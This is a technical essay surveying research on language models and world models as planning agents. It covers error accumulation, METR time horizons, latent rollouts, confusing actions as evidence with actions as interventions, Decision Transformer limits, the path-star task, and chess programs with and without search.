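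Voting works only if the samples do not share their mistakes. In two runs over the same 10,000 random steps, no step went wrong in both. Long or badly formatted answers were more likely to share mistakes, so the system discarded them. One difficult step still took 18 rounds of voting. The exponential formula assumes that errors are independent, but that independence also makes them easy to remove by voting. Correct answers can be matched exactly because an arrangement of disks is discrete, whereas predicted latent vectors seldom match exactly. Averaging the vectors would leave small errors that pass to the next step.

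The result shows reliable execution, not planning, because the researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps. The arrangement of disks is an explicit state written as text, like the written order of the five cups. *LEAD* (2026), which tests language models on the same puzzle, describes such step-by-step execution as a way to eliminate errors that build up through the context.

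Practical tasks seldom divide so neatly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures AI agents by their 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. Most of the tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's latest results are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

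Individual time horizons are rough estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Such errors are far too small to explain an increase from about two hours to about a week. If the exponential formula were right, the error rate per hour of work would have had to fall by a factor similar to that increase, so the formula would be compatible with rapid progress.

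The pattern of failures also fits the formula badly. If every hour of work carried the same independent risk of failure, the 50% horizon would be about three times as long as the 80% horizon (ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 ≈ 3.1). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that it is four to ten times as long for a range of models, and gives METR's estimates for public models in early 2026 as 12 hours for the 50% horizon and 1.5 hours for the 80% horizon. Under the formula, a model that completes 80% of 1.5-hour tasks should complete only 17% of 12-hour tasks, but METR estimated 50%.

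The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Many failures therefore seem to come from something the model cannot do, and the risk of slips building up over a task explains only some failures.

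### Rollouts in latent space

Errors carry over from step to step in a latent rollout just as they do in text. Because latent states are vectors, an error has a size. Suppose each prediction adds an error of 0.01 and each step multiplies the existing error by a. After n steps the total is

0.01 × (1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹)

With a = 0.9, the accumulated error never exceeds 0.1. With a = 1 it reaches 0.5 after 50 steps, and with a = 1.1 it reaches 11.6. Small errors in a ball's predicted position shrink as the ball settles at the bottom of a bowl, but they grow when two billiard balls collide. The same sum applies to errors in predicted frames. A latent state has an advantage if it leaves out things whose prediction errors grow quickly, such as the movement of leaves in the wind, but it cannot leave out the billiard balls if the task is to pot one. Cui and colleagues' regret bound for latent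 planners also grows with the number of steps.

*The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) examined how far ahead latent models can guide a robot. The researchers built a world model on each of five visual encoders by training a predictor to forecast the next latent state from recent states and an action. They did not train the encoders further. V-JEPA 2 and V-JEPA 2.1 had learned by latent prediction from video, VideoMAEv2 by reconstructing pixels, VideoPrism by matching videos with text, and DINOv2 from still images. The main tests used 16 simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door or pushing an object, that take an expert 16 to 53 steps.

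The test of a model's useful range started partway through an expert demonstration and compared the expert's next five steps with 100 random five-step sequences. The model predicted the states that each sequence would produce. A sequence's score was the smallest distance between any predicted state and the state the expert actually reached a given number of steps later. The model passed at that number of steps if the expert's actions beat at least 90% of the random ones on average.

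With these five-step rollouts, the models passed only for targets up to five or ten steps ahead, depending on the encoder. On recordings of a real robot, this range was zero to five recorded steps, though the two kinds of step are not directly comparable. A predictor 81 times larger was more accurate but had the same range. For V-JEPA 2.1, training the predictor on its own five-step rollouts instead of on single steps extended the range from five steps to ten. Training on longer rollouts gave no further gain.

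Another experiment suggests that something other than growing prediction errors causes this. The researchers replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which makes no prediction errors, and measured distance by the true positions of the hand and objects. The planner still planned five steps ahead. When the target moved from five to twenty steps away, success fell from 92% to 41%, almost the same as the learned model's 40% at twenty steps.

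The problem was the score, because a planner that looks only five steps ahead and rewards closeness to the target will reject a necessary detour, such as moving a robot's gripper away from the target position before grasping an object. In a drawer-closing task with the target twenty steps away, the expert's actions scored worse than about three-quarters of the random sequences. When the model predicted all twenty steps, the expert's actions scored better than every random sequence. A value function could also account for detours, but these planners did not have one.

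Prediction errors still did some harm. With a nearby target, the learned model succeeded 76% of the time and the simulator 92%, although their scores measured distance differently. Over 20 or 30 steps, the best model's predictions easily separated the expert's actions from random ones, but were much less reliable at separating them from slight variations, because errors had grown large enough to hide small differences between plans. Alrasheed and colleagues did not test a model that rolls frames forward, so their results don't show which kind of rollout deteriorates faster.

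Within its useful range, a latent model can also improve a policy that does not plan. The researchers trained π₀, a network that maps camera images and a written instruction directly to robot actions, on the same kind of task. At each step, π₀ proposed eight action sequences, and the world model chose the one it predicted would come closest to a nearby target. Success across the 16 tasks rose from 65% to 77%. On close variants of the training tasks it rose from 25% to 49%, but on tasks with new objects or movements it stayed below 7%, because choosing among proposals cannot help when all of them are bad. The targets came from expert demonstrations, and π₀ did not receive them when it ran without the world model. However, an untrained world model with the same targets made the policy worse, so the gain depended on learned predictions.

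### Open and closed loops

Alaswad and colleagues call the latent state an anchor because feedback can correct it. This combines the form of the state with the presence of feedback, which are separate. Control engineers call a system open-loop if it acts without observing the results, and closed-loop if it observes them and adjusts. A latent state doesn't act as an anchor when a model rolls it forward without new observations, because each predicted state carries over the errors of the previous one.

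Alrasheed and colleagues tested the same latent model with open-loop and closed-loop planning. In the open-loop test, the planner received one picture at the start and then planned from its own predicted states. In the closed-loop test, it received a new picture after every step and replanned, as in model-predictive control.

| Rollout length and target | Success, open loop | Success, closed loop |
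|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, picture of the finished task | 23% | 30% |
| 30 steps, picture of the finished task | 36% | 52% |
| 5 steps, expert subgoals 5 steps ahead | – | 76% |

The longer rollouts used six times as much computation, but they still achieved 47% in the closed loop when computation was held equal. Feedback helped most when the planner also predicted far enough ahead, because an accurate estimate of the present state did little for a planner that could not predict which actions led to a distant goal. Subgoals helped even more, but they came from an expert's solution of the same episode, and a robot would normally have to find its own.

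Language models can also work in open or closed loops. In the addition task, they worked in an open loop because they never found out whether a total was right. A coding agent that runs its program after every change works in a closed loop. METR gives debugging a complex system as a typical long task, in which each fix reveals new problems. The agent learns from a failed test that it has gone wrong, and often where, which raises its chance of recovering. This feedback helps whether the agent represents the program as text or as a latent state.

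Feedback helps only if it reveals the mistake. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on METR's new tasks that call for judgement. When the models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff considered none of them useful. No program can check such a design, so an agent may work for a long time without discovering that its idea was poor. A robot has the same difficulty if its camera cannot show that its grip on a cup is too weak, and predicting latent states would not supply the missing observation.

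## Actions as evidence and actions as interventions

A model trained on other agents' behaviour can confuse what an action indicates with what it causes. This happens when something missing from the model's input influenced the recorded actions, and it affects latent-state models as well as models that predict observations. The training objective is therefore not the main cause of the error, contrary to premise 4 (that predicting observations confuses seeing with doing).

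### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with an example. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew.

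The model predicts the expert perfectly. It gives each box a probability of one half, and once the expert opens the left box, it predicts a prize with certainty. But suppose the model now has to choose for itself. It picks "left" at random from its own probabilities and then treats that choice as if the expert had made it:

P(prize on left | a = left) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1

P(prize on left | do(a = left)) = ½

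The 1 and the 0 in the first line are the probabilities that the expert opens the left box when the prize is on the left and when it is on the right. They do not belong in the second line, because the model chose without knowing where the prize was. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake of including them there self-delusion.

The mistake does no harm if the game ends there, since the boxes were equally good, but it does when the agent has to act again. Suppose one of two slot machines pays out 60% of the time and the other 40%, and the recorded expert chose the better one 90% of the time. The model tries machine A and loses. The loss alone should lower the probability that A is the better machine from 50% to 40%. A model that also counts its own choice as expert evidence multiplies the odds by nine and arrives at 86%. After a second loss on A, the correct probability is 31%, but a model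 that counts both of its choices as evidence arrives at 97%.

Ortega and colleagues simulated a similar game with five machines. When the model treated its choices as evidence, it settled on the wrong machine in two of three runs. In one of those runs, it chose the same machine in 19 of 20 rounds, even though it paid out only five times. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it picked the best machine in at least eight of the last ten rounds of every run.

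Trained networks can infer a hidden cause from one of its effects. This inference is correct when the effect is an expert's action, but wrong when it is the network's own action. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) studied transformers that see one effect of a hidden cause and predict another. Editing the network's internal estimate of the cause shifted the prediction by the amount that Bayes' rule prescribes.

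Language models are vulnerable to this problem because people often write from knowledge that isn't elsewhere in the text. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that has to name the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". When a person writes that name, it is good evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper, so the model may continue as if its own guess were a fact.

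### Teaching a model which actions are its own

The remedy is not to treat the model's own actions as evidence about hidden causes, while still using the results of those actions as evidence. This requires knowing the causal structure. If the organisers had put the prize in whichever box the expert opened, the records would look the same, but opening the left box really would ensure the prize was there.

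Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that uses an expert who is present throughout training. The agent predicts the expert's next action, then acts. The expert reveals what they would have done, and the method penalises the agent if it gave that action a low probability. The method then discards the expert's answer and continues the episode from the agent's action. The agent learns to predict observations in the ordinary way. The procedure resembles DAgger but addresses a different problem, because self-delusion would persist even if the learner had unlimited data and predicted the expert perfectly.

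Recordings of an expert can't replace the expert. If the agent opens the right-hand box but the recorded expert opened the left, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. A recording in which the expert opened the right-hand box doesn't show this either, because the prize was probably in a different place in that recording. Ortega and colleagues conclude that demonstrations are not enough in general without assumptions about the hidden causes.

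The problem disappears if no hidden cause affects both the actions and the results, and it is small if the observations soon reveal the cause. For example, a coding agent that can open a file has little reason to rely on a guess about its contents.

### Evidence about who is acting

The hidden cause can also be the policy that produced the recorded actions. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Choosing three diamonds always wins. Choosing a heart first wins half the time, whatever follows. Choosing a diamond first and then any heart loses.

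Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random. In an eighth of games the player starts with a diamond and wins, and in a quarter the player starts with a heart and wins. If asked to play like a winner, the model therefore starts with a diamond only a third of the time. When it does, it plays two more, because every winner who started with a diamond did so. A diamond is the better opening for this model, but its training data come from players who were likely to lose the game through their later choices. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence.

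Retraining the model on its own games fixes the fault. The table shows the results when each new model learns from the previous model's games and again imitates the winners.

| Games the model learned from | Chance of starting with a diamond | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/3 | 67% |
| First model | 1/2 | 75% |
| Second model | 2/3 | 83% |
| Third model | 4/5 | 90% |

Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges to an optimal policy if the agent sees the state, the game has a fixed length and ends in success or failure, and the original players tried each action at least some of the time. They also trained a transformer on every possible game of noughts and crosses, then retrained it twice on its own games. Its average score when moving first against a random opponent rose from 0.71 to 0.83, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half.

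They also tested whether retraining reduces self-delusion, using a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game. The correct settings of the other five varied, and only the expert players knew them. The model learned from the experts that flipping one of those five always set it correctly. After training on its own attempts, a measure of this false confidence fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate hardly changed (16% before, 17% after), as expected, since the model still had no way of knowing the five settings.

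### Asking for a high return

Decision Transformer turns reinforcement learning into sequence prediction by putting the desired result into the input. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) rewrite each recorded episode as

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …

where R̂ₜ is the return-to-go, the sum of all rewards from step t to the end. A transformer learns to predict each action from what precedes it, including the return that the episode went on to achieve. To use the model, someone sets R̂₁ to a high return. After each action, the program subtracts the reward received from the target and asks for the next action.

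The method can do better than the behaviour it learned from. For example, Chen and colleagues trained the model on random walks through a small network of points, with a penalty of 1 for each step before the goal. Some walks reached the goal quickly by chance, so the model produced shortest paths when asked for the highest return. On a standard set of simulated walking and running tasks, Decision Transformer scored an average of 74.7, compared with 63.9 for Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a strong method that learns values from recordings. On Atari, it roughly matched or beat CQL in three of four games but was far behind in the fourth.

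These tasks involve little chance. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show what goes wrong when chance matters. Suppose an agent can take a safe action that always pays 1, or one of two gambles. One gamble also pays 1 half the time, but its losses are so large that it averages −2.5. The recorded players chose among the three actions equally often, and the other gamble never pays exactly 1. If the model is asked for a return of 1, the probability that it gambles is

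(⅓ × ½) / (⅓ × ½ + ⅓ × 1) = ⅓

and its average reward is ⅓ × (−2.5) + ⅔ × 1 = −0.17. Asking for a return of 1 leaves out every episode in which the gamble lost, so the model copies lucky players as readily as careful ones. More data from the same players would not change the calculation.

Paster and colleagues prove that the method reliably achieves a goal only if knowing that an episode reached the goal gives no extra information about how the environment responded to the actions. In a simplified version of the sliding puzzle *2048*, in which new tiles appear at random, Decision Transformer won 57% of games at best, and CQL won 70%. Using all 5 million frames of recorded play instead of 5% did not help. Paster and colleagues then grouped the recordings by what the player did, removed information about luck from the grouping, and replaced each episode's return with its group's average. The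 same transformer won 81% of games when trained on these averages.

The failure comes from treating a desired result as if it were an observation. It does not depend on modelling sequences, since a simple network without a transformer did about as badly on the gamble and on *2048*. A better latent state would not help either, because the agent in the gamble already has complete information about its situation.

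Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give conditions under which asking for a return does work:

- From every starting state, the recorded players achieved the requested return with probability at least α.
- Each action has one usual result, and something else happens with probability at most ε.
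- The target falls by the amount of each reward received, as in Decision Transformer.

If an episode has H steps and each pays at most 1, the average return then falls short of the request by at most

ε (1/α + 2) H²

With ε = 0.001, α = 0.1 and H = 10, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. Raising ε to 0.01 increases the bound to 12, which is more than the possible 10 and so guarantees nothing. If the environment is deterministic after the initial state and the data include the best possible return, the method finds an optimal policy.

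Sometimes the method fails whatever target is chosen. Suppose a good action succeeds 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, but the recorded players took the good action only 10% of the time and the bad one otherwise. Successes with the good action then make up 9% of all episodes, and so do successes with the bad one. An agent conditioned on success therefore picks each action half the time and succeeds half the time.

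Even when outcomes don't depend on chance, the method can fail to combine parts of different recordings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this "the central limitation" of Decision Transformers. Suppose the recorded travellers who left home for the station all boarded the wrong train and earned 0, while those who stayed at home earned 1. Other travellers, who started at the station, took the right train and earned 10. The best recorded return from home is 1, so an agent asked for that return stays at home. Q-learning would give the station a value of 10 and pass that value back to the journey from home. The sequence model fails here because it cannot share values between episodes, not because it confuses observing an action with intervening.

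### Does a transition function solve the problem?

Alaswad and colleagues argue that a transition function f(s, a) treats the action as an intervention because the action is a separate input. They call this property "present by construction rather than by emergence". The prize game shows why a separate input isn't enough. If a latent-state model learns from the expert's records, f(start, open left) will predict a prize every time, because training still fits the function to P(Y | a). Alaswad and colleagues concede this risk for passive data.

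A latent-state model can make this mistake even when a model that predicts observations would not. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that goes into a forest and is equally likely to meet a teddy bear or a grizzly bear. The reward is 1 for hugging the teddy, −0.5 for hugging the grizzly, and 0 for running away. In the past, the agent could see which bear it had met, and it nearly always hugged teddies and ran from grizzlies.

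Suppose a model learns to predict the reward from the starting point and the sequence of actions, without observing which bear appears. In the training data, a reward of 1 nearly always followed "go to the forest, then hug", so the model predicts about 1. The true average for hugging whichever bear appears is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−0.5) = 0.25. If the agent could also stay at home for a reward of 0.6, a planner using this model would wrongly choose the forest, where even the best policy earns only 0.5 on average.

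A model that predicts each observation and feeds it into the next step avoids this error, because it generates a bear before it predicts the result of the hug. Models that roll a latent state forward from actions alone can make it. Rezende and colleagues give MuZero as an example, though they note that other parts of its design reduce the effect. Dreamer should be less prone to the error, since it samples a new code at every step and the code can record which bear appeared.

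Rezende and colleagues repair the latent model without making it predict whole observations. Agents often replace their intended action with a random one in order to explore. If the model also predicts the intended action, z, and takes it as input, it can separate the cases in which the agent meant to hug from those in which it meant to run but hugged anyway. The effect of an action a on the result y is then

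P(y | do(a)) = Σ P(z) P(y | z, a)

where the sum runs over the possible intentions. For an agent that always means to hug teddies and run from grizzlies, this gives the correct 0.25. In a small version of *Pac-Man*, tree search earned clearly more reward with the corrected model.

A transition function can also fail when nothing is hidden, if the data have too little variety. Suppose the recorded driver brakes at every red light. A model can ignore the pedals and still predict correctly that the car will stop. It will then make the same prediction when a planner evaluates accelerating instead. Nam and colleagues describe this as a world model degenerating into a predictor of behaviour.

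Actions learned from video can also include irrelevant causes. *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) examines models that compress the change between two frames into a code and treat the code as the action. Training by reconstruction encourages the code to include anything that helps predict the next frame, such as the continued movement of the background. A robot's motor commands can't control that movement, so they are hard to match to such a code.

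*OnlineWM* (2026) changes a world model's training data by connecting the model to a simulator. The method looks for actions whose effects the model predicts incorrectly, and trains the model on what different actions would have done. This made the model's predictions respond more accurately to actions. The benefit comes from being able to try different actions, which a system that predicts observations could also do.

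### What reinforcement learning changes

When a language model learns by reinforcement, it acts on the history it can see. Nothing outside that history influences both its choice of action and what follows, apart from random sampling, which has no connection with the hidden facts. For a model that takes in the whole history h, seeing and doing then coincide:

P(o | h, a) = P(o | h, do(a))

In the prize game, a model that chooses which boxes to open finds the prize half the time, and this rate appears in its records. Reward also corrects the confusion between luck and skill, because the agent receives the gamble's losses as well as its wins, and an average reward of −2.5 makes it less likely to gamble.

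Douglas and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why further training on a language model's own outputs makes it a better agent, though they tested the idea only on small transformers in simple games. Sinha and colleagues found self-conditioning in some language models, but not in those trained by reinforcement learning to reason. The idea would also fit this result if the models that self-conditioned treated their own wrong answers as evidence of a careless writer.

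Reinforcement learning corrects only errors that affect the reward. If nobody checks who wrote the research paper, a confident guess of "Maxwell" may be rewarded as much as the right name. Reinforcement learning also usually adjusts the probabilities of the model's own tokens, not its predictions of what the environment will return. A model may therefore learn to act well and still give wrong answers about what an untried action would do.

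### Adapting to a changed world

Knowing the effects of one's own actions is only part of causal knowledge. An agent may also have to cope with changes that others make to its environment. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that can cope with a wide enough range of such changes must have learned an approximately correct causal model, whatever its architecture or training.

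They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has already received a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment before judging which patients are at risk. To judge well, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms.

The proof shows how to recover this knowledge from the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent bets on rain after seeing whether a passer-by has an umbrella, then hears that someone has given umbrellas to everybody. If it knows that rain leads people to carry umbrellas, and not the reverse, it will ignore the umbrella and bet according to the ordinary odds of rain. An investigator can vary such changes, note when the agent changes its bet, and work out which variables affect which, and how strongly. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the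 recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall.

Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, as with a bet on the weather, so it doesn't directly cover a robot that moves things around. They expect it could be extended. The 2025 theorem by Richens and colleagues does cover such actions, but only in an environment whose rules stay the same. The first theorem also requires the agent to make good decisions after changes to every variable in the environment, which is far more than any existing test of an agent checks.

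An agent with a strong incentive to learn a causal model may still lack the data to do so. Records of rain and umbrellas can fit "rain causes umbrellas" and "umbrellas cause rain" equally well, and Richens and Everitt point out that training on reward can't show which is true if the agent's data don't. The agent needs to see what happens when somebody hands out umbrellas, or to have another source of knowledge. Text can provide that knowledge because people write down what causes what, including the results of experiments that the agent could never carry out.

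## Planning with and without an explicit model

Premise 5 is that planning needs an explicit model, a separate component that an agent can query about actions before taking them. Several systems make good long-term decisions without one, so the premise is false as stated. But search makes strong chess programs considerably stronger, and the best chess programs that don't search learned from programs that do.

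An agent can take future consequences into account without searching when it acts. Training can shape its weights so that a single pass through the network produces an action with good long-term results, as an experienced chess player sees a good move without calculating. This kind of planning is built into the policy, and the case against autoregressive models depends partly on whether next-token training can produce it.

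### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, devised a very simple planning task that next-token training fails to teach. Several arms of equal length lead away from a central node. The model receives a list of all the links in random order, the start and the goal, and has to write out the path between them. Here is a small case with two arms:

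```
        4 → 9 → 1
      ↗
    7
      ↘
        3 → 8 → 5
```

With start 7 and goal 5, the answer is 7, 3, 8, 5. The numbers change in every example, so the model cannot memorise paths. Only the first step involves a choice, and working backwards from the goal makes it easy because each node has just one link leading into it. Here, 5 comes from 8, 8 comes from 3, and 3 comes from the start.

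Next-token training does not lead the model to this method. The training uses teacher forcing, so at every position the model receives the correct answer up to that point, regardless of what it would have written.

| What the model sees | What it must predict | An easy way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| The links, start, goal, then 7 | 3 | None, because 7 leads to both 4 and 3 |
| The same, then 7, 3 | 8 | Find the link that starts at 3 |
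| The same, then 7, 3, 8 | 5 | Find the link that starts at 8 |

The model soon learns to look up the link that starts at the latest node, which is enough to predict every step but the first. Those steps then stop contributing to the loss, so they can no longer train the model to work backwards. Only the first step still contributes, and guessing between its two arms gives a loss of one bit. To do better, the model has to perform the whole chain of backward look-ups correctly, because a chain with one wrong look-up is no better than a guess. If it had ten candidate operations for each of five steps, it would have to find the one combination in 100,000 that works, with no sign of progress on the way. Parity is hard to learn for the same reason.

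Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks on 200,000 examples each. These included a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, which carries a running state forward. All of them fitted the training data, but on new graphs they chose the right arm about as often as random guessing would. When the researchers supplied a first step along a random arm, the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

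This weakness in Sutskever's argument differs from the case of a rarely useful fact, which barely affects the loss. Here, planning lowers the loss by a full bit in every example with two arms. A perfect next-token predictor would solve the task, but training doesn't find one.

### Changes that solve it

The simplest remedy is to reverse the answer. If the model has to write 5, 8, 3, 7, each step is a single look-up, and even networks trained from scratch learn the task. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried replacing the answer with dummy tokens during training, so that the model had to work out every node from the graph alone. Networks trained this way solved some of the easier graphs, but in most cases they could not even fit the training data.

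Training a model to predict two tokens at a time works better than training it to predict one. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, trained transformers on graphs with two arms and five nodes on each path. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed at 50% however much data they used, while training on the next two tokens reached 100% with half a million examples. In the small graph above, a model that has written only 7 would have to predict both 3 and 8. The 8 is easy to find because it links directly to the goal, and the network can then find the 3 by following one more link back. Huang and colleagues prove, for a simplified two-layer transformer and a shorter path, that the extra target trains the first layer to attend to the goal and the second to follow the link backwards.

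The benefit extends to tasks without this shortcut. When every node on the path branched, models given ordinary training learned to plan as the data grew, but less efficiently. On a logic puzzle that asks for true-or-false values satisfying a list of conditions, accuracy rose from 10% with one predicted token to 87% with seven. On the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, it rose only from 60% to 65%. Teoh and colleagues also got almost perfect scores on path-star with Next-Latent Prediction.

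Ordinary next-token training can also succeed if the examples are more varied. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) got it to work on small graphs by randomly masking parts of the answer, placing the goal at different points along an arm, or mixing arms of different lengths. Each change creates some easier versions of the problem, so a model can learn to go back one link before it learns to go back two. None of the changes worked reliably as the arms became longer or more numerous.

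Frydenlund also doubts that the difficulty has much to do with planning. In one experiment, the model first had to list the two ends of every arm, which requires following links but not choosing between arms. Only 4 of 80 training runs learned the task, so following an unbranched chain internally seems to be the hard part.

These results separate two claims that critics of next-token prediction often combine. The formula (1 − e)ⁿ describes a model that has learned the right token for each step but occasionally makes an error when it generates a long answer. A program that checks the answer and backtracks could correct those errors. The path-star model has a worse problem, because it never learned which arm to choose. But Huang and colleagues' successful models also generate one token at a time, each from the tokens before it, so autoregressive generation doesn't prevent planning here. The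 failure comes from how the training examples and the loss interact, and *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) likewise attributes it to optimisation under the next-token objective.

The task also doesn't show that current language models are unable to find a path through a graph. Nagarajan rejects this reading in an *FAQ* about the work, and agrees that reinforcement learning or a chain of thought can solve the problem. He raises the open question of whether a better pretraining loss might use the same data more efficiently.

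### How many steps fit into one pass

Large language models can plan a few steps ahead without writing out the intermediate steps. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used the same star-shaped graphs but asked only for the first node on the correct arm. Because none of the path is revealed, the model has to trace the arm within one pass through the network. They trained each model on arms of a single length, so it could not build up from short arms to long ones.

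| Model | Longest arm on which it beat chance |
|---|---|
| Small transformer, trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt and its reasoning switched off | 7 steps |

An enormous increase in scale therefore added only a few steps. Models trained on arms of six steps or more did no better than guessing, but some trained on shorter arms could handle arms of up to eight steps. So the networks could carry out a longer chain than they could discover when the only feedback was whether the final answer was right. Xu and colleagues mention earlier work in which small transformers learned at least 15 steps from a mixture of easy and hard examples.

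The ceiling disappeared when the researchers trained a model to write out the path backwards before answering. The model solved arms of 20 steps, the longest they tried, after only 20 training updates.

### Chess without search

Chess provides stronger evidence for absorbed planning, because a good move often depends on a long sequence of replies and almost every game soon reaches a position nobody has seen. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to play without searching. Stockfish, a leading chess program, estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in positions from 10 million human games, which gave 15.3 billion examples. The transformer learned to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move, and it plays the legal move with the highest prediction.

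The transformer reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each requiring a sequence of correct moves. Only 1.3% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in training, so the transformer must have learned something general about which moves work out well. Under premise 5, this should not happen on unfamiliar problems.

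But the transformer was trained on Stockfish's evaluations of legal moves, rather than to predict the next move in records of play. One computer would have taken about 24 years to calculate these evaluations in sequence. Ruoss and colleagues found that a smaller transformer solved 83% of puzzles when trained on the evaluations, but 66% when trained to predict only Stockfish's preferred move. Much of this gap came from the number of training examples, since each position has about 30 legal moves to evaluate but only one best move.

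A general language model's score gives a rough idea of how much can be learned from ordinary text. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct solved 66.5% of the puzzles by continuing the record of the game's moves so far. It was far weaker than the specialised transformer, but much better than one would expect from a model that only copied familiar games.

Playing without a plan could also keep the transformer from finishing a won game. When several moves were all almost certain to win, it gave them nearly the same value and could switch between ways of winning. Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions.

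### Look-ahead inside a network

A network that does not search through an explicit tree may still look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the transformer that proposes moves in the chess program Leela Chess Zero, without the tree search that normally accompanies it. The transformer processes the 64 squares much as a language model processes tokens, but all at once, so it is not autoregressive.

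The experiment used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. Each puzzle was paired with a slightly altered position that had a different best move. The network's internal vector for one square was then copied from the altered position into its computation for the original. If this changed the network's choice of move, the vector must have contained information the network needed.

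The square where the player would land two turns later, after the opponent's reply, was unusually important. Replacing its vector at one layer had an average effect equivalent to reducing the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. For the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role, the effect was equivalent to reducing it only to about 37%. Jenner and colleagues also found a part of the network that passes information from the square of the later move to the square of the present one. A simple probe predicted the later move from the network's vectors with 92% accuracy.

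The puzzles were chosen to require look-ahead, so they don't show how often the network uses it. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network's look-ahead depends strongly on the position. In some cases the network processed information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considered more than one line of play. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) found that learned preferences can override this look-ahead.

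Leela's network is good evidence that a policy can contain something like a small search. It is weaker evidence that next-token prediction can produce such a policy, because the network learned from self-play with tree search.

### What search adds

Ruoss and colleagues also tested Leela and AlphaZero with and without their tree search. Each program has a network with one output for proposing moves and another for valuing positions. The ratings below come from a tournament between the programs and are not comparable with ratings from games against people.

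| Player | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, proposed moves only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, values only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, with 400 simulations per move | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, proposed moves only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, values only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, with 400 simulations per move | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's estimates | 2299 | 95.4% |
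| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

Search raised both programs' ratings by more than 400 points over their best versions without search. On the usual rating scale, a player with that lead can expect to score more than 90% against the weaker player. Puzzle scores rose less, partly because they were already close to 100% and partly because a full game gives a player without search many more chances to make a mistake than a puzzle does.

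The table may even understate the value of looking ahead, because the "values only" players already use the rules of chess to look one move ahead. Their networks only evaluate positions, so choosing a move requires comparing the positions after each legal move.

Search is most valuable when the model it uses is accurate. AlphaZero and Leela search using the exact rules of the game, whereas MuZero has to learn its model. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that more search per move made MuZero stronger at Go but helped only slightly in Atari, where the benefit soon levelled off. MuZero played Atari well even when it took its actions directly from its policy, without searching. Search still contributed to that result, because the policy had been trained throughout to match the results of search.

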